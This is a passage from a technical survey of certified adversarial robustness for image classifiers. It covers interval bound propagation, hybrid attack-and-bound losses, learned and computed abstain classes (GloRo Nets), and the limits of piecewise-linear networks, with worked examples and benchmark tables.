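| $2x_1-x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| $x_1-2x_2$ | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| $a$ | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
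| $b$ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

The last layer outputs $4a$ for "cat", $3a+b$ for "dog" and $b-a$ for "truck", which gives scores of 2.8, 2.1 and −0.7. The "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by $a-b$, which is at least $0.4-0.2=0.2$, and the "truck" score by $5a-b$, which is at least $2.0-0.2=1.8$. These lower bounds are the worst-case margins. Both are positive, so the network provably classifies every permitted input as "cat".

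The proof fails if one bounds the scores first and subtracts afterwards, because the lower bound for "cat" is then 1.6 and the upper bound for "dog" is 3.2. These bounds use $a = 0.4$ for one class and $a = 1.0$ for the other, but $a$ cannot have both values at once. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last layer, much as the margin Lipschitz constant $K_{ji}$ uses the difference of two weight vectors.

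For training, the worst-case margins take the place of the ordinary score gaps in cross-entropy. If $m_i(x)$ is the worst-case margin over rival $i$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{wc}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-m_i(x)}\Big).$$

LMT's loss has the same form, with $m_i=f_y-f_i-\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. In the example, the plain loss is 0.42 and the worst-case loss is 0.69. Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted average of the two. They start with only the plain loss and end with equal weights, while $\varepsilon$ grows from zero to its target. They found this schedule necessary. They also got higher verified accuracy with cross-entropy than with a hinge loss on every dataset and network size they tried. Anil and colleagues had preferred the hinge loss, but they compared it with LMT's offset in 1-Lipschitz networks.

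*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) introduced a method that predates IBP and gives tighter bounds but requires more computation. Where the input to a ReLU may be negative or positive, the method replaces the ReLU's graph with a triangle that contains it. Finding the worst case over everything the triangles allow is a linear program. Any feasible solution to the program's dual gives a valid bound, so there is no need to solve the dual exactly.

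The triangles preserve some information about which neurons vary together. In the example, $b$ reaches 0.2 only at the input (0.6, 0.2), while $a$ falls to 0.4 only at (0.4, 0.4), so the true worst-case margin over "dog" is 0.4. The triangle relaxation gives exactly that value, whereas IBP gives 0.2.

Training with the tighter relaxation is slower. For a small network on MNIST, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. Yet IBP usually produced better networks. It lowered the best earlier verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tighter relaxation did better only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

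A loose bound can do so well because the weights adapt to it during training. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval arithmetic alone gives a verified error of 68.44%, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image lowers this by only half a percentage point. But these networks classify clean images poorly. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, IBP training certified 6.13% of the images at 1/255 and raised the clean error from 48.84% to 84.04%.

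### How interval bounds restrict a network

Suppose two units both copy an input $x$, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but IBP assigns it an interval from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ because it doesn't track that the copies are equal. The loss penalizes this width as if the result really varied with the input. Gradient descent can reduce the width only by shrinking weights or switching units off, even where the network was never sensitive to the input, so it removes useful features along with vulnerable ones. The error in the intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the problem worse in deeper networks.

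Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured the effect in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark that retrains the main methods under common conditions. Their measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the IBP bounds. A value near 1 means that training has made interval arithmetic almost exact for the network. At the smaller budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had values close to zero. The relation was unclear at the larger budgets, where all the networks had much higher tightness and some with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy.

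Inactive units are a limited explanation for differences in accuracy between methods. On MNIST, two of the most accurate methods had more inactive units than plain IBP at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but fewer at 0.3.

Replacing loose bounds with tighter ones usually makes training worse in practice. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, so gradient descent finds worse weights even though the bound at any given weights is more accurate. IBP has the advantage that its loss changes smoothly.

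### Losses that mix attacks with bounds

Since about 2022, the most successful methods have kept IBP but reduced its influence on the loss. Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so a mixture of the two is often a closer estimate than either alone.

SABR, a method that Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first runs PGD to find a damaging input and then applies IBP only to a small box containing it. The box lies inside the permitted region and has half-width $\lambda\varepsilon$, with $\lambda$ below 1. In the example, the most damaging input is (0.4, 0.4). With $\lambda=0.5$, the small box in that corner is centred at (0.45, 0.35). Over this box $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and $b$ is always zero, so IBP now gives a margin over "dog" of 0.4, the exact value. This is not guaranteed in larger networks, because the true worst case may lie outside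 the small box.

De Palma and colleagues (2024) mixed the two endpoints directly. Let $m^{\text{adv}}$ be the vector of margins at the attacked input and $m^{\text{IBP}}$ the vector of worst-case margins. Their CC-IBP loss applies cross-entropy to the mixed margins

$$(1-\alpha)\,m^{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,m^{\text{IBP}},$$

while their MTL-IBP loss mixes the finished losses, $(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}$. In the example the attack loss is 0.591 and the IBP loss 0.685, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the two mixtures come to 0.637 and 0.638. Both losses are what De Palma and colleagues call expressive. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the loss rises continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP, so one can tune the amount of regularization to the budget.

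The drawback is that the training loss no longer bounds the worst-case loss. A network may reach a low mixed loss and still have no guarantee on its training images, so a stronger verifier has to prove robustness after training. CTBench uses one based on branch and bound, which splits a ReLU that could be either active or inactive into two cases and repeats this until every remaining case is simple enough to bound. With $N$ such ReLUs there may be $2^N$ cases, and Mao and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds per image.

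The table gives their results as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Ordinary training of the same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
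| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Mao and colleagues extrapolated the certified accuracies of zero for adversarial training from the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified in the time allowed. The same network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, so it may well be robust on many images for which nobody can produce a proof. With MTL-IBP, accuracy under attack was 67.69%, only about three points above the certified accuracy.

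At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and more than eleven in clean accuracy, while SABR improves on IBP by somewhat less. MTL-IBP also has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but it beats IBP by only 0.13 points, and nearly all of its gain is in clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that much of the advantage claimed for recent methods at large budgets disappears when IBP gets the same tuning and verifier. Part of the remaining difficulty seems to come from the images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods failed on 452 of the 10,000 test images, but they would have failed together on almost none if their failures were independent.

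Mao and colleagues restrict the benchmark to $\ell_\infty$ because, they say, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. This seems to conflict with the Lipschitz methods, which by 2020 had produced weak Euclidean certificates on Tiny ImageNet. Because of the restriction, the two lines of work seldom appear in the same table.

Newer work improves the attack-based part of the loss by using a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture and receives only adversarial training, so it is accurate but hard to certify. De Palma trains the certified network to imitate the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues leave the IBP term unchanged and train the certified network so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the clean image. In a common set-up, they report certified accuracy up to 5.40 percentage points higher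 than with feature imitation.

### An output for refusing to answer

All of these losses require the network to give the right label everywhere in the box, but for many uses it would be enough to avoid a wrong one. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, give the example of a medical system that requests further tests when a scan is suspicious. They add an output class $a$, for "abstain", with its own trained weights, and measure two kinds of error. The clean error is the share of ordinary inputs that the network misclassifies or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share for which some perturbation within $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong label rather than an abstention. Both are needed because a network that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero but a clean error of 100%.

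The simplest such classifier has no learned abstain class. It takes an ordinary classifier and refuses any input closer than some distance $\gamma$ to a decision boundary. To fool it, an attacker must cross the boundary and then travel a further $\gamma$, which only works if the clean input was within $\varepsilon-\gamma$ of the boundary to begin with. Let $F(t)$ be the share of inputs whose distance to the boundary is below $t$, counting distances as negative for misclassified inputs. Then

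$$\text{clean error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma).$$

Nobody can compute these distances exactly for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimate them by attacking every incoming input. (The computed extra class of 2021 uses a Lipschitz certificate instead.)

Their preferred method, CARL, learns the classifier and the region of refusal together. One version of its loss on an attacked input $\tilde x$ is

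$$-\log\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_a(\tilde x)\big).$$

If the network gives 5% to the true class and 90% to the abstain class, this loss is 0.05, whereas the usual cross-entropy would be 3.0. Allowing the network to abstain can simplify the decision boundary. When two neighbouring training images belong to different classes, the boundary no longer has to weave between their boxes, because the network can assign the space between them to the abstain class.

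CARL had lower clean and adversarial error than the distance rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To test CARL, Laidlaw and Feizi devised six attacks that search for inputs it mislabels instead of refusing to classify. This was the right test, because many earlier detectors had failed against attacks on the detector and classifier together. As with any attack, the measured adversarial error is only a lower bound on the true error.

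Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for two classes with fixed boundaries, enlarging the region of refusal always raises the clean error and lowers the adversarial error. The classifier then refuses some clean inputs it used to get right and some perturbed ones it used to get wrong. The theorem does not cover joint training, which can also move the boundaries.

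### Certifying the learned class

Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter supplied the missing proofs in 2021. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) set out the method, and extend it, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. An input of class $y$ counts as verified if, for every wrong class $k$,

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(f_y(x')-f_k(x'),\ f_a(x')-f_k(x')\big)\ \ge 0.$$

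At every point of the box, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as class $k$. Which of them does so can vary from point to point, so the condition is weaker than requiring the same one to do so across the whole box.

It also makes the minimum harder to bound. The method replaces the larger of the two leads with a weighted average of both, which is never larger. Suppose a hidden value $t$ ranges from 0 to 1 over the box, the true class leads $k$ by $0.6-t$, and the abstain class leads it by $t-0.3$. Each lead can become negative, so neither class is guaranteed to beat $k$ on its own. But their average is 0.15 for every $t$, so the larger lead is always at least 0.15, which proves the condition. In a real network, IBP supplies the range of the hidden values, and the algorithm searches for the weights that give the best bound.

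The training loss has three terms. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on clean inputs, and the second is the IBP loss without the abstain class. The third uses the smaller of two cross-entropies at each permitted input, one with the true class as the target and one with the abstain class. IBP bounds the worst case of this value over the permitted inputs. Baharlouei and colleagues leave the abstain scores out of the softmax sum in that bound, so that the loss penalizes wrong classes more than refusals.

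They then give a toy example in which one abstain class is not enough. The genuine data cluster around 0 and the adversarial data around −10 and 10. One linear abstain score can rise on only one side, so it misses half of the adversarial data, and the best error rate is about 34%. With two abstain classes, one for each side, the error rate drops below 10%.

On CIFAR-10 with small networks, results improved up to four abstain classes and then declined, and ten classes did worse than one. Several of the classes had come to catch the same adversarial images, a failure that Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy. In the toy example, if both abstain classes start on the same side, neither moves across because small changes to the weights don't reduce the error. To prevent degeneracy, Baharlouei and colleagues add a penalty on any abstain class whose average weight in the verification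 bound falls below a threshold. With this penalty, performance was nearly constant from four abstain classes to twenty.

The table shows their results for larger networks on CIFAR-10, all verified with interval bounds. Verified error here is the share of test images that fail the condition above.

| Budget | Training | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | IBP, no abstain class | 50.51% | 68.44% |
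| 8/255 | One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 16/255 | IBP, no abstain class | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | 66.25% | 64.57% |

At 8/255, adding one abstain class lowers verified error by 4.8 points but raises error on clean images by 5.1 points. At the larger perturbation budget, the abstain classes lower both errors. With several abstain classes, a tighter verifier reduces verified error to 57.55% and 62.81%.

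These figures are not comparable with certified accuracy, because they count a refusal as safe. In the last row the verified error is lower than the clean error, which would be impossible without an abstain class, since a clean image lies in its own box. The network must be refusing at least 1.7% of clean test images, which count as errors in the clean column and as successes in the verified column. The IBP baseline is also weaker than it could be. In CTBench, a well-tuned IBP network at 8/255 has a verified error of 64.72% with no refusals. That is about one point worse than the network with one abstain class, but its clean error is lower, at 51.49%. Mao and colleagues used a stronger verifier, which may account for part of the improvement over the baseline.

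### Detection at ε and classification at half of ε

How much easier can detection be than classification? Tramèr gives a precise answer in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Take a classifier $f$ with an option to refuse, and call it robust at $x$ if it labels the clean input correctly and, at every point within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or refuses. From $f$ one can build a classifier $g$ that never needs to refuse such inputs and is robust at half the distance. Given a possibly perturbed input $\hat x$, $g$ works as follows:

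1. search all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ does not refuse;
2. return the label that $f$ gives to that point.

Suppose $f$ does not fail at $\varepsilon$ on $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search must succeed, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. Any point the search finds is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so by the triangle inequality it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Since $f$ accepts that point, its label there is correct. Hence $g$ can fail at $\varepsilon/2$ only on inputs where $f$ fails at $\varepsilon$.

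The reduction also works in the other direction, turning a robust classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector at $\varepsilon$. The distance rule of Laidlaw and Feizi with $\gamma=\varepsilon/2$ gives one such detector, which refuses any input whose label changes somewhere within $\varepsilon/2$. A clean input passes if the classifier is robust there. If an attacker moves that input by up to $\varepsilon$ and the result also passes, the label is constant within $\varepsilon/2$ of each point. Both regions contain the midpoint, so the two labels agree.

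Step 1 makes $g$ inefficient because it may require searching every point in a box with thousands of dimensions. Gradient descent cannot replace this search, since failing to find an accepted point would not prove that none exists. The theorem therefore does not provide a usable classifier, and detectors may still be much easier to train or run. Learned abstain classes may also still be useful, but the theorem shows that, if computing time is ignored, they can increase the robustness budget by at most a factor of two.

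Given that factor, a stricter test than the table above is whether a detector at 16/255 does better than a certified classifier at 8/255, as it should. MTL-IBP in CTBench certifies 35.41% of test images at 8/255. Running the verifier on every incoming image and refusing those that fail would give a detector that is correct on those images and safe for them up to 16/255. The network with several abstain classes labels only 33.75% of clean images correctly, so it cannot be both correct and safe on more than that. The comparison favours the newer network, and verification can take many minutes per image, whereas a learned class needs one pass through the network. With the 2018 network of Gowal and colleagues and fast interval checks, the share certified at 8/255 is 31.56%. On this evidence, the learned class's main practical advantage is speed, and its advantage in robustness is small or absent.

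The factor of two applies only when the attacker can move an input a limited distance. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an input's internal features any distance, but only along a random direction. If the classifier must always give a label, some class fills at most half of a sufficiently large ball, so a long random move takes inputs out of that class with probability close to one half. A classifier that refuses to label anything far from its training examples is much harder to fool, because the random line must pass close to an example of another class, which is very unlikely in a space with many dimensions. Refusing therefore provably protects against this attacker better than any rearrangement of the class boundaries can.

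## 2021: an extra class computed from the Lipschitz bound

A learned abstain class has its own weights, so a verifier still has to prove that the network abstains on every harmful perturbation. In 2021 Leino and colleagues proposed an extra class with no weights. They compute its score from the other classes' scores and the network's Lipschitz bound. This score is the highest whenever the top ordinary class leads the others by too little to certify the prediction. They write the extra class as $\bot$ and call these classifiers GloRo Nets, short for "globally robust".

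### Global robustness

Local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input. Global robustness is a property of the whole classifier. A classifier $F$ that may output $\bot$ is $\varepsilon$-globally robust if any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other have the same label, unless at least one of them is labelled $\bot$:

$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2)=\bot.$$

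Without $\bot$, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this condition. If two inputs have different labels, the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, and at least one step must have endpoints with different labels. With $\bot$, the classifier can separate every pair of classes with a band of refusals at least $\varepsilon$ wide. Refusing every input would also satisfy the definition, but such a classifier would be useless. The aim of training is to put the bands where there are few real inputs.

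Leino and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an ordinary classifier and discards each prediction that fails a certificate at $\varepsilon/2$ already has a globally robust system. Their conference slides define a globally robust classifier as one that, at every input, is either locally robust at $\varepsilon/2$ or outputs $\bot$. GloRo makes this refusal one of the network's own outputs, so training can act on it.

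### The score of the extra class

Let $j$ be the class that the network predicts at $x$, and let $K_{ji}$ be the margin Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the gap between $j$ and a rival $i$ can close. The extra class has the score

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\big(f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ji}\big).$$

Each term is a rival class's score plus the most that its gap to $j$ can shrink within the budget. If the network's last layer is linear, $K_{ji}=\|w_j-w_i\|\,L_h$ as before. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) write the GloRo score in this form in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*.

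For the cat photograph, the scores were 3.0 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and −0.6 for "truck", with constants of 1.0 for "dog" and 4.0 for "truck".

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | "dog" plus $\varepsilon K$ | "truck" plus $\varepsilon K$ | $f_\bot$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | cat |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | tie |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | $\bot$ |

The tie occurs at a budget of 0.9, the certified radius found earlier. "Dog" determines the score of $\bot$ at budgets below about 0.87, and "truck" determines it above that.

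Leino and colleagues first present a simpler version that bounds each class separately and uses $K_i+K_j$ in place of $K_{ji}$. It assumes the predicted class's score falls as fast as possible while the rival's rises as fast as possible. For "cat" and "dog" the sum is about 4.24, so $f_\bot$ would be 4.12 at a budget of 0.5, and the network would reject a photograph that it can certify using $K_{ji}$.

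Suppose the extended network does not output $\bot$ at $x$. Since $f_\bot(x)$ is at least as high as every rival's score, only $f_j(x)$ can exceed it, so by the definition of $f_\bot$, $f_j(x)>f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ji}$ for every rival $i$. Each gap $f_j(x)-f_i(x)$ divided by $K_{ji}$ is then greater than $\varepsilon$, so the certified radius exceeds the budget and the original classifier is locally robust at $x$. This guarantee applies to the original classifier's label. The extended network may still output $\bot$ at another point in the ball, because that point may be too close to a boundary.

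Global robustness at $\varepsilon$ requires computing $f_\bot$ with radius $\varepsilon/2$. Any two accepted inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other then have the same label, because their midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both and so must share the label of each.

A network built this way must reject every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original decision boundary, since a certificate there would be false. The number of other inputs it rejects depends on how loose the Lipschitz bound is and how well the scores reflect distance to the boundary.

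### Training with a class that is never correct

Training data mark the true class of each image with a 1 and all other classes with a 0. GloRo adds another 0 for $\bot$, which is therefore never the right answer, and applies ordinary cross-entropy to the extended scores:

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)}+e^{f_\bot(x)-f_y(x)}\Big).$$

For the cat photograph at a budget of 0.5, the extended network gives "cat" a probability of 50%, $\bot$ 30%, "dog" 18% and "truck" 1%. The loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for the plain scores.

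The gradient of the loss with respect to $K_{ji}$ is $\varepsilon\,\bar p_\bot$, where $\bar p_\bot$ is the probability of $\bot$ and $i$ is the rival that attains the maximum. Here it is about 0.15. Because $K_{ji}$ is a product of the layers' norms, this gradient reaches the weights of every layer and pushes their norms down. Scaling up the scores no longer lowers the loss on an input that misses its target. For example, at a budget of 1.0 the photograph's loss is 1.06, and multiplying the last layer by ten raises it to about 4.0.

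Only the rival class that attains the maximum contributes to $f_\bot$ at each training step. Hu and colleagues later changed this with a loss called EMMA.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant modelled on TRADES, an adversarial training method that separates being right from being stable. TRADES uses attacks, so it underestimates the worst case, whereas the GloRo variant uses the certificate and overestimates it. Write $p$ for the class probabilities without $\bot$ and $\bar p$ for those with it. The loss is

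$$\ell_T=-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $\bar p$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Adding $\bot$ scales all the other probabilities down by the same factor, $\bar p_i=(1-\bar p_\bot)\,p_i$, so the divergence from $p$ to $\bar p$ simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=-\log(1-\bar p_\bot).$$

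(The paper prints the two arguments in the opposite order. Read literally, that divergence would be infinite, because the plain network gives $\bot$ a probability of zero.)

The first term rewards predicting the correct label. The second doesn't depend on the label and penalizes any input that the network comes close to classifying as $\bot$. At $\lambda=1$ the two terms add up to $-\log\bar p_y$, the ordinary cross-entropy with $\bot$ included. A larger $\lambda$ therefore puts more weight on certifiability and less on accuracy. For their main networks, Leino and colleagues used 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST with a budget of 1.58. On Tiny ImageNet they raised $\lambda$ from 1.2 to 10 during training.

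Their ReLU networks had higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy with the variant than with plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, with $\lambda=1.2$, certified accuracy increased from 49.3% to 51.0% and clean accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, with $\lambda$ rising to 10, certified accuracy increased from 13.2% to 15.6% and clean accuracy fell from 31.3% to 27.4%. Other settings, such as the initial weights or the number of epochs, also differed between these runs, so $\lambda$ may not account for all of the change.

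### Why a global constant can be enough

GloRo's global bound is justified by the theorem, described earlier, that a global constant can certify any finite set $S$ of points that local constants can certify. The proof constructs a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest point in $S$. With two labels, the score is $d(x)/\varepsilon$ for the label assigned to $x$ and $-d(x)/\varepsilon$ for the other, where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface $B$ on which the label changes.

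The slope of this score never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, and the proof has two cases. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on opposite sides of $B$, the line segment between them crosses $B$ at some point $c$. Each point is at least as close to $B$ as it is to $c$, so $d(x_1)+d(x_2)\le\|x_1-x_2\|$. If they are on the same side, one route from $x_1$ to $B$ goes through $x_2$, so $d(x_1)$ exceeds $d(x_2)$ by at most $\|x_1-x_2\|$.

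With more than two classes, the class of the nearest point gets the score $d(x)/\varepsilon$ and all others get zero.

The classifier in this proof is a nearest-neighbour rule that has memorized $S$. For it to reach a given certified accuracy on test images, $S$ would have to include those images and their labels, which are unavailable during training. The classifier's local slope equals the global constant everywhere. Training does not seem to achieve this equality. In the CIFAR-10 network, the steepest slopes that Leino and colleagues could find near test images averaged 3.7, while the global bound was 15.8.

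### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) strengthened the theorem to cover all inputs instead of a finite set, and also found an obstacle to using it. The construction starts with any classifier whose scores have a finite Lipschitz constant and keeps its decision boundary. It replaces the scores with $d(x)$ for the predicted class and zero for the rest, where $d(x)$ is now the distance to that boundary. Every difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, by the same two cases as above. The certificate therefore accepts $x$ exactly when $d(x)\ge\varepsilon$, so it accepts every robust input and no others.

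The new scores have to curve because the inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a corner in the decision boundary form an arc. ReLU and MinMax networks can't produce an exact arc because they are piecewise linear, so each of their scores consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The Lipschitz test accepts inputs whose margin is at least $\varepsilon K$, so the boundary of the accepted region also consists of flat pieces.

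Leino's example has two inputs and a boundary where $\max(x_1,x_2)=0$, which makes a right-angled corner at the origin. A network with two hidden MinMax units can compute the scores 0 and $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and the product bound gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. The point (0.4, 0.4) is robust at a budget of 0.5, because the nearest boundary point is the origin, about 0.57 away. But its margin is only 0.4, so the certificate fails even though the Lipschitz bound is exact.

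The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose that $n$ flat boundaries meet at right angles, and consider the cube of side $\varepsilon$ that faces the corner. If the network's scores follow the flat boundaries, the certificate accepts nothing inside this cube. The only points in it that really are within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary make up a fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2+1)}$$

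of its volume. That is 79% for two dimensions, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Some refused points are as far as $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary, which for a hundred dimensions is ten times the budget. This is a thought experiment, and it leaves open how many sharp corners a trained image classifier has near real images.

A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curve if it has enough pieces. Leino generated points that curve around the right-angled corner, exactly $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, and trained MinMax networks on them with the GloRo loss. Two hidden units are enough to represent a boundary that makes every point robust. Certified accuracy improved with 20 units but came close to 100% only with 200. Leino concludes that certification required 100 times the minimal capacity, but the experiment tested only these three sizes, so the requirement lies between 10 and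 100 times.

The smaller networks flattened the corner, since a wider angle leaves fewer robust points uncertified. In real networks, too, the limitation may therefore appear mainly as lower clean accuracy, and an attack on the finished network would not reveal it. A network with more capacity can round off the scores, but training does this only where a corner comes close to a training image, so a robust test image near another corner may still go uncertified.

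Leino proves that even an exact local Lipschitz constant leaves some robust inputs uncertified in piecewise-linear networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because averaging over noise rounds off the corners, and Leino suggests that this may be one reason for its higher certified accuracy. As a remedy, Leino proposes an activation function that is smooth and, like MinMax, preserves the length of gradients.

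### The 2021 results

The table gives the main results of Leino and colleagues as percentages for clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy. On MNIST, a budget of 1.58 is enough to turn two pixels from black to white.

| Training | MNIST, 1.58 | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0 / 45.4 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 31.9 / 0.0 | 35.9 / 19.4 / 0.0 |
| GloRo with MinMax | 97.0 / 81.9 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 69.2 / 58.4 | 35.5 / 32.3 / 22.4 |
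| GloRo with ReLU | 92.8 / 67.0 / 51.9 | 67.9 / 61.3 / 51.0 | 27.4 / 25.6 / 15.6 |
| BCP | 92.4 / 65.8 / 47.9 | 65.7 / 60.8 / 51.3 | 28.8 / 26.6 / 20.1 |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 88.1 / 67.9 / 44.5 | 60.1 / 56.2 / 50.9 | ran out of memory |
| Randomized smoothing | 99.0 / – / 59.1 | 74.1 / – / 64.2 | 23.4 / – / 16.9 |

With MinMax, GloRo certified more test images than either of the other deterministic methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it certified 58.4%, about seven points more than BCP, and its clean accuracy was more than eleven points higher. Later papers give GloRo's certified accuracy there as 60.0%. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2% on CIFAR-10, but fewer images than GloRo on the other two datasets. On MNIST at the smaller budget of 0.3, the methods were closer, with GloRo certifying 95.7%, Wong and Kolter's method 94.0% and smoothing 97.4%.

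Much of GloRo's advantage comes from its MinMax activation function. BCP and Wong and Kolter's method analyse ReLU specifically, and adapting them to MinMax would be difficult. With ReLU, GloRo's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 51.0%, level with the other two. On Tiny ImageNet it is 15.6%, well below BCP's 20.1%, although Leino and colleagues write that GloRo with ReLU matches or beats both methods. That ReLU network was trained for fewer epochs than the MinMax one, so better tuning might narrow the gap. On these figures, the computed class alone gives about the same certified accuracy as the older methods on CIFAR-10, and its main benefit is that it works with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is known.

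The paper's appendix lists more methods on CIFAR-10, using the figures originally published for them. The orthogonal convolutions of Li and colleagues certified 58.7% and a newer kind by Trockman and Kolter 59.1%, both slightly above GloRo, while LMT certified 38.1%. Leino and colleagues call these ball-park comparisons because network sizes and data processing differ.

GloRo's clearest gain is in computing time and memory. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 1.8 seconds for ordinary training, 6.9 for GloRo, 47.5 for BCP and 517 for Wong and Kolter's method (on a different graphics card). GloRo ran for 800 epochs and BCP for 200, so training took about an hour and a half for GloRo and two hours and forty minutes for BCP. The gap is wider on Tiny ImageNet, where GloRo took about 9 hours and BCP 23. GloRo also used 10.4 megabytes of memory per image in the batch there, compared with 715 for BCP. Certifying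 the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds for GloRo, 5.8 seconds for BCP and 42 minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network still classifies 69.2% of test images correctly under a PGD attack, so up to 10.8% of the test set may be robust but uncertified. Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs between which the margin changes as steeply as possible, and found a slope of 11.0, which is 70% of the global bound. If 11.0 were the true Lipschitz constant, certified accuracy would rise to about 64%, so a tighter bound could close at most about half of the gap to PGD. The search reached 83% of the bound on MNIST and 47% on Tiny ImageNet, but searching gets harder as images get larger, so the Tiny ImageNet bound may be tighter than the 47% suggests.

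### Guarantees for sets of labels

Some images have more than one reasonable label. A satellite image of a road through farmland may count as "highway" or "annual crop", and a small perturbation that swaps the two does little harm. The standard certificate would still reject the image. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) changed the formula for $\bot$ to allow for such cases.

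Leino and Fredrikson require that, for some $k$ up to a limit $K$, the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes stay the same throughout the $\varepsilon$-ball. They call this relaxed top-K robustness, and for $K=1$ it is ordinary local robustness. They don't fix $k$ in advance because the condition for a fixed $k$ can be harder to satisfy than ordinary robustness. If the scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the first class is safe, but a slight change can swap the second and third and so alter the top two.

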